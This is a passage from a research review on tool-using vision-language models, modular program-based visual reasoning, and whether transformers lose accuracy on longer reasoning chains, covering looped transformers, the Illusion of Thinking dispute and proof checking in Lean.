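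*SpatialClaw* (2026) describes an NVIDIA system in which a vision-language model writes one block of Python, sees the numbers and pictures it produces, and then writes the next block. The model's instructions include a procedure for cases where two sources of evidence disagree, such as what the model sees and the result of a geometric calculation. *SpatialClaw* reports an average accuracy of 59.9% across 20 spatial reasoning benchmarks, 11.2 points higher than a recent competing agent. According to the trade article *NVIDIA Research Bets on Code Not Tool Calls*, all six models tested also did better with the system than without tools.

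Greater flexibility can weaken the link between program and answer. In *pySpatial* (2026), a language model writes a program that reconstructs a scene in 3D and renders it from new viewpoints. A vision-language model then receives the program's output, the original pictures and the question, and gives the final answer. People can read and edit the program, but they can't tell from it whether the vision-language model used the output.

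### Models that learn to call tools

In another line of work, a vision-language model learns by reinforcement learning to call tools itself, without a separate planner. Earlier tests of whether such models use their image crops gave mixed results, and two studies from summer 2026 measure what the tools add to accuracy.

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) further trained Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image, on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional relations, such as which of two objects is higher or closer. They tested it on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions of this kind. The reward depended on the answer, with no penalty for attempts that exceeded the limit on tool calls. Use of the zoom tool fell from about 20% of attempts early in training to about 2% by step 80, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

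The model could apparently do without the tool, so Kim and colleagues trained another copy with the tool banned from the start, and it reached 58.1%. They take the 1.1-point difference as a sign that early tool use, like scaffolding, helps a model learn to reason without tools. But the difference is small, and separate training runs of the same model could differ by as much.

They then tried rewarding tool use directly. One of the two rewards, borrowed from DeepEyes, adds a bonus λ to a correct answer if the attempt used a tool:

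$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tool used}]$$

With the bonus, the model kept using the tool, but accuracy hardly improved. Kim and colleagues found that its reasoning and crops became more repetitive during training, as they had without the bonus. In one example, the model kept zooming in on a man's face when the answer depended on a stroller and a door. Adding a reward for varied attempts gave the best accuracy, even though tool use still declined. What the model explored during training seems to have mattered more than how often it called the tool.

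Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, compared five tool-using models with themselves. Each model answered every question five times with tools forbidden and five times with tools available. Wang and colleagues call a question easy for a model if at least four of its five answers without tools were right, and hard if at most one was. With *u* = 1 for an answer that used a tool, *c* = 1 for a correct answer, and *N* questions in total, they define:

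$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{x \in \text{hard}}\sum_{i=1}^{5} u_{x,i}\,c_{x,i}, \qquad \text{Harm} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{x \in \text{easy}}\sum_{i=1}^{5} u_{x,i}\,(1 - c_{x,i})$$

Gain is the share of all answers that used a tool and got a hard question right. Harm is the share that used a tool and got an easy question wrong. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Tool use on hard questions | Tool use on easy questions | Gain | Harm | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without |
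|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.6 | 46.9 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| CodeV | 14.8 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Metis | 32.6 | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| Beacon | 94.8 | 77.1 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 53.5 | 51.6 |

For the first four models, having tools changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. DeepEyesV2 used a tool almost every time, and its losses on easy questions cancelled most of its gains on hard ones. Thyme and CodeV called tools more often on the questions they could already answer.

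Gain and harm also contain some noise. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time without tools will get at most one of five attempts right about 53% of the time, so the question will often count as hard. If the model then calls a tool that does nothing useful, 30% of its answers will still be right and will count as gain. The reverse happens with harm. The simple difference in accuracy, in the last two columns, is more reliable evidence.

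Beacon is Wang and colleagues' own model, and its training addresses both problems. If any attempt in a group solves a question without a tool, correct answers that used a tool earn a reward of 0.25 instead of 1. If every attempt fails, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies a hint that doesn't contain the answer, and training keeps the successful attempts that follow, with the hint removed. Beacon gained 1.96 points from tools, more than any other model in the comparison. Without tools, it scored 1.8 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, so roughly half of its improvement on these benchmarks doesn't depend on having tools at test time.

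### Modular systems against direct ones

Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Before You Answer*, survey more than 100 studies and argue for systems with explicit steps. They say that models that answer directly rely on shortcuts, recombine familiar parts poorly, and gain less from extra data and computing power when a question needs several steps. Their history of the field places programs that call vision models early and vision-language models that do their own planning last.

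The most informative comparisons put a modular system next to one of its own components. In each row below, the direct model is either the general model that the modular system calls for help or the same model without tools:

| Benchmark | With programs or tools | Answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, subset | VisProg 50.5% | ViLT 47.8% |
| GQA | ViperGPT 48.1% | BLIP-2 44.7% |
| GQA, another subset | VADAR 46.1% | GPT-4o 54.9% |
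| CLEVR | VADAR 53.6% | GPT-4o 58.4% |
| Omni3D-Bench, strict scoring | TVP 33.3% | GPT-4o 27.2% |
| VSP, planning in pictures | GPT-5 with tools 71.4% | GPT-5 55.6% |
| V*, attributes of small objects | GPT-5 with tools 67.0% | GPT-5 72.2% |

The GPT-5 scores come from *AdaReasoner* (2026), which reports similarly mixed results for the open model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. Tools raised the model's score on VSP from 39.1% to 45.0% but lowered its score on V*'s attribute questions from 79.1% to 62.6%.

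Programs helped the weaker vision models of 2022 and 2023 on ordinary questions about photographs, but they made GPT-4o worse on the same kind of question. Stronger models still benefit from programs when the task involves measuring, calculating or planning a route. When the task is mainly to look carefully, a detector or a crop can discard something the model would have noticed. TVP's results fit this pattern, since its lead over GPT-4o came almost entirely from questions with decimal answers.

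A stronger model often adds more than tools do. On 13 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B averages 52.9% without tools, and Beacon, the tool-using model built from it, averages 59.0%. Most of that gain comes from Beacon's first stage of training, on 45,000 worked solutions, which raised the average to 56.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presumably had no such tools, averages about 74.8%. It beats Beacon on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, ties on V*, and loses only on the hard version of VisualProbe, a test of searching large pictures, by 40.6% to 50.0%. The comparison shows that a small model with good tools can match or beat a much larger one at finding small details, but not at mathematics or puzzles, where the gap is often 30 points or more. Because Gemini is far larger than Beacon, the comparison can't show what tools would add to Gemini, and newer closed models have since come out.

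Direct models are also faster and simpler to run than programs. VADAR takes about 42 seconds to write and run the program for one question, not counting the time it spends building its functions.

The strongest remaining argument for programs is that people can repair them. Gupta and Kembhavi tested this on two other tasks, naming the people or objects in a picture and editing pictures on request. They used the intermediate results of failed programs to reword the instructions, for example so that the detector looked for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". The F1 score for naming rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy on editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. They measured these gains on the same examples that people had just inspected, so the results show how well a person can fix a known failure but not whether the system would do better on new instructions.

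## Do today's language models still lose accuracy on longer chains?

VADAR's programs and Beacon's tool calls both come from transformers, the attention-based networks that now do most multi-step reasoning. Whether a transformer loses accuracy on longer chains depends on how it works through them. Researchers have measured clear losses when models answer in a single pass through their layers, and also when they write out every step as text without outside help. Models can also hand steps to a tool, such as a Python interpreter, or to a program that checks them. When a program can check each step, models now complete extremely long chains.

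### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates all the tokens' vectors at the same time. Every question goes through the same number of layers, however hard it is. An operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass.

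*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". An ordinary transformer retrieves the performer, John Lennon, in its early layers and his spouse, Yoko Ono, in later ones. Each layer has its own weights, so if only the early layers store the fact about the marriage, the model can't retrieve it in the later layers, after it has identified Lennon.

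The limit is looser than one step per layer, because a layer can combine several parts of a chain at once. Ten family relations can shrink to five, then three, two and one in four rounds. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified transformer with *L* layers that can tell whether two points in a network are connected at distances up to 3 to the power *L*, which is 81 for four layers. But the model learns this solution only when most training examples are within that range. Kohli and colleagues also summarise experiments in which trained models needed layers in proportion to the number of steps.

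### More layers for longer family stories?

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (April 2026), Alicia Curth and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether transformers use more of their layers on longer chains. They generated CLUTRR family stories of two to ten relations, without distracting facts. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the model had to give the answer as the next token, in one pass. They tested five families of pretrained models (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and LLaMA) with 117 million to 14 billion parameters.

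One of their methods, the logit lens, shows what the model would answer if it stopped early. It takes the final token's vector *h* after layer *l* and feeds it straight into the model's output stage:

$$\tilde p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)\big)$$

Here LN is the model's final normalisation and *W*ᵤ is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token.

Their other method, causal patching, shows where a piece of information is at each layer. They change one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changes. They then rerun the changed story but copy in one vector from the original run, at one token and one layer. With *d* as the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, the recovery is:

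$$R = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

If *d* is 4 in the original run, −4 in the changed run and 2 after the copying, the recovery is 0.75, which means the copied vector carried most of the information at that point.

In all the pretrained models, family words became likely answers about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the largest models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer appeared several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference and did badly at every length. In patching experiments, models generally began to mix information between tokens earlier when the story was longer. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their depth.

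They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They updated all the weights in some models and trained only small additions to the attention layers in others, a method called LoRA. Both groups learned stories of up to ten relations. On stories of 11 to 15 relations, the LoRA models kept their accuracy, but the fully trained ones lost some. The fully trained models also produced answers to harder stories in later layers, so they may have lost accuracy because they spread the work over all their layers, leaving none spare for longer chains.

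The LoRA result is a rare case in which one-pass answers stay accurate on longer chains, but the test is somewhat easier than its chain lengths suggest. CLUTRR's family trees have only three generations, so longer stories contain a higher share of sibling relations, which usually leave the answer unchanged. Curth and colleagues warn that long stories may contain shortcuts.

### Writing out the steps

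A model that writes its steps as text runs through all its layers again for every token, and each pass can use everything written so far. The amount of sequential computation therefore grows with the length of the text, but a mistake in the text can cause errors in later passes.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for a general limit. According to Kohli and colleagues' summary, transformers handled three multi-step tasks by matching parts of them to patterns rather than working through them systematically, and this failed as the tasks became more complex. Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also attributes to the paper the argument that errors must compound as an output gets longer. At 99.99% accuracy per token, an output of 10,000 tokens would be perfect only 37% of the time. Lawsen objects that this calculation leaves out a model's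 ability to recognise its limits and adapt to them.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (December 2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues studied the combination problem with newer training methods. They created biographies of fictional people and trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on questions about them. Some facts were in the model's weights from training, and others appeared only in the text supplied with the question. The main test used questions that need both kinds of fact, such as the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The model learned to write out each step before the answer.

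Cheng and colleagues compared two training orders. One started with worked examples of the combined questions. The other started with the two skills separately, using questions that needed only remembered facts and questions that needed only supplied ones. Both then continued with reinforcement learning on combined questions, with a reward for right answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the number of steps:

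| Test questions | Training order | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sequences of familiar relations | Combined questions first | 77.6 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| New sequences of familiar relations | Separate skills first | 75.2 | 56.7 | 61.9 | 66.7 |
| At least one relation that no training question used | Combined questions first | 25.0 | 44.0 | 35.6 | 15.2 |
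| At least one relation that no training question used | Separate skills first | 59.8 | 49.3 | 47.9 | 30.4 |

Accuracy on five-step questions, the hardest case, doubled from 15.2% to 30.4% when the model was trained on the separate skills first. About 5% of the training questions had five steps, so this result measures performance on a rare length rather than an unseen one. The test was also small, as the published percentages are consistent with 12 and 24 correct answers out of 79.

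The better evidence for teaching separate skills first comes from questions of all lengths. Over three training runs, that order averaged 48.8% on questions with an unfamiliar relation, compared with 31.5% for the other order. The two did equally well on new sequences of familiar relations. However, the separate skills included chains of two to five steps, so the model then only had to learn to switch between remembered and supplied facts. Even with this advantage, it got more than two-thirds of the hardest five-step questions wrong.

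### Four puzzles and a dispute

Much larger models were the subject of Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which came out in June 2025. The researchers, at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write long working before their answers, on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
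- In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row swap sides, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Software simulators checked every move. Accuracy fell as each puzzle grew, and beyond a certain size it was close to zero for all the models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail at eight (255 moves). Near the size where accuracy collapsed, models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping, so the difficulty wasn't only in finding a method.

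A constant chance of error per move can't explain these results, because the first mistake would then come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. Claude's first mistake came around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing, it failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

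Lawsen's reply, mostly written by the language model Claude Opus, attributes the collapse to the design of the tests. One objection is that, at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for a full list of moves for only about 12 disks. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues that models cut long lists short on their own, and quotes one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

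Some of the failures are plainly mistakes, however. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B makes 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, then illegally puts disk 5 on top of disk 3. It makes more illegal moves and declares the puzzle finished at move 63, although seven disks need at least 127 moves. The model was answering without extended working, so the example shows that such errors happen but not how often larger models make them.

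The objection to River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues counted these unsolvable puzzles as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that a boat for *k* people, with *k* at most three, can carry at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across. By this rule, the three-pair puzzle is solvable with the boat for two that Shojaee and colleagues used, so the objection does not apply to the failure at 11 moves.

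Lawsen also points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but each is easy to determine, while the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes how fast solutions lengthen as a puzzle gets larger from how many moves are possible at each point. With ten disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, while Checkers Jumping with ten pieces of each colour takes 120.

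Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This changes the task, because the model plans and a computer carries out the steps, as in VisProg. The result is evidence that the models could supply the method, but it doesn't contradict the finding that they failed when they had to carry it out move by move. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so neither side's results show how far current models get unaided.

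### Reusing one block of layers

A looped or recurrent-depth transformer removes the fixed limit on layers by running the same block of layers repeatedly, as the MAC network reuses one cell:

$$h^{(t+1)} = B_\theta\big(h^{(t)}\big)$$

Here *h* holds the vectors for all the tokens, and the block *B* uses the same weights θ on every loop. Some versions also add the original input again on each loop. Unlike MAC, a looped transformer has no weights specific to a single step, so it can run more loops on a harder problem than it ran in training.

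Despite this similarity, three of the main studies of looped transformers on longer problems do not cite the MAC network. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) traces the idea through Neural GPUs and Universal Transformers, the latter from the same year as MAC. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) traces it to the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation. The two lines of work seem to have developed separately.

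*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024), presented at a 2025 conference, is one of the three. It trained models on tasks with a known repeated step. For example, to find the parity of a string of digits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), each loop can shift the string by one place and combine one more digit with the running result. The model learned only from final answers, but it was also told how many loops to run on each example. A seven-digit string therefore trained the result after seven loops and an eight-digit string the result after eight, which pushed the repeated block towards a step that works at any point. After training on strings of up to about 20 digits, the model was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40. On addition and copying problems ten digits longer than those in training, ordinary transformers failed, while the looped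 model remained almost perfect.

For most questions, no one knows in advance how many loops are needed. Kohli and colleagues, whose study is the second of the three, therefore trained without this information. Their model had to memorise 2,000 facts about 200 invented entities and then follow chains of relations through them in one go, without writing anything down. They trained several versions on chains of up to 12 relations:

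- With six loops in training, the model could follow chains of up to 14 relations.
- With eight loops in training, it reached 19.
- With a random number of loops between two and eight, it also reached 19.

All these gains depended on running extra loops at test time. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not generalize to longer chains at all.

As the model ran more loops, the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong one rose to a peak and then shrank, an effect known as overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains. Kohli and colleagues reduced wasted loops by stopping when the output had nearly stopped changing and the model's confidence in it was fairly high.

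In the researchers' first dataset, models trained on chains of up to 40 relations did well on chains of 80, but patching showed that the models were mostly using the last few relations, which were often enough to determine the answer. The researchers then made every relation lead from different entities to different entities, so that the answer always depended on the starting point. As with CLEVR's effective questions, the original chains had required less reasoning than their length suggested.

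### Why extra loops stop helping

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026), the third study that doesn't cite MAC, examined what the loops compute. In Fan and colleagues' design, the model keeps the current entity at the answer position and moves its attention one relation further with each loop. This closely resembles MAC's division between a memory state and a control state, although nobody built that division in. In Kohli and colleagues' design, the intermediate results instead move along the row of relations.

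Both mechanisms kept working beyond the 11 relations of the training chains, then broke down. With 29 relations, the first design got the next step right only 5.5% of the time between steps 12 and 19. When Liang and colleagues replaced its stored result with the one from the same loop of a shorter run, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The relations were the same, so most of the errors came from the degraded stored result.

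The next step in a chain can also fail to use a result that is still readable. In the second design, the model's output stage could still identify an old result 96.9% of the time, but the score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector, which the researchers had measured elsewhere in the chain, raised it to 0.698. Modules on CLOSURE had a similar problem when they received inputs in a form that their usual neighbours did not produce.

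Liang and colleagues describe the chance that all *K* steps are right as a product in which the error rate *h* can differ from step to step:

$$S_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1 - h_k)$$

With a constant error rate of 1% per step, 75% of 29-step chains would be correct. If the rate stayed at 1% for 12 steps and then rose by one percentage point at every step, only about 14% would be correct. A rising error rate can make accuracy drop sharply beyond the training length even if no step fails completely.

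Yang, Huang and colleagues derive another reason for a limit from a simplified looped model that decides which points in a network are connected. Each loop triples the distance that information can travel but also mixes in a small error that makes unconnected points look connected. The useful signal after *t* loops is multiplied by γ to the power (3ᵗ − 1)/2, where γ is a number that training leaves slightly below 1. If the signal keeps 99% of its strength after three loops, it keeps about 75% after six and 8% after eight. In their experiment, a block trained with three loops on paths of four points was exactly right on paths of 16 points with six loops, but wrong with too few or too many.

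Better training can move the limit. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a version with controlled updates advanced a cellular automaton, a grid that changes by a fixed rule, to a depth of 60 in every training run. Most of these models are tiny, though. Liang and colleagues examined models with three layers, and Kohli and colleagues describe their experiments as intentionally small and warn against applying the results directly to modern language models. A breakdown after 20 or 30 steps in such a model is evidence about its design and training, but doesn't set a limit for large models, which can also write down intermediate results.

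### Long chains with a checker

A checker changes how errors accumulate because a wrong step no longer has to affect the next one. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, a perfect checker rejects every wrong step, and the model can try each step up to *r* times. If the attempts are independent, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability:

$$P = \big(1 - (1 - p)^r\big)^n$$

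At 90% accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps would practically never succeed without retries, but with ten independent attempts at each step, only about one chain in ten million would fail. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, but the calculation shows why checking matters more as chains get longer.

Mathematics has the most complete checkers. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct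 the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

The number of lines overstates the length of the chain, because a later version of the proof has only 76,000 lines and many lines don't depend on one another. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed the later version in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis". Even this shorter version is far longer than any chain in the puzzle or family-story tests. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis". Whatever causes models to lose track of a few hundred Hanoi moves doesn't prevent a system with a checker from completing a much longer argument.

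Visual reasoning has no equivalent of Lean, which checks every step of a proof. A Python interpreter reports an error when a program crashes, but not when a detector labels a shadow as a cube.
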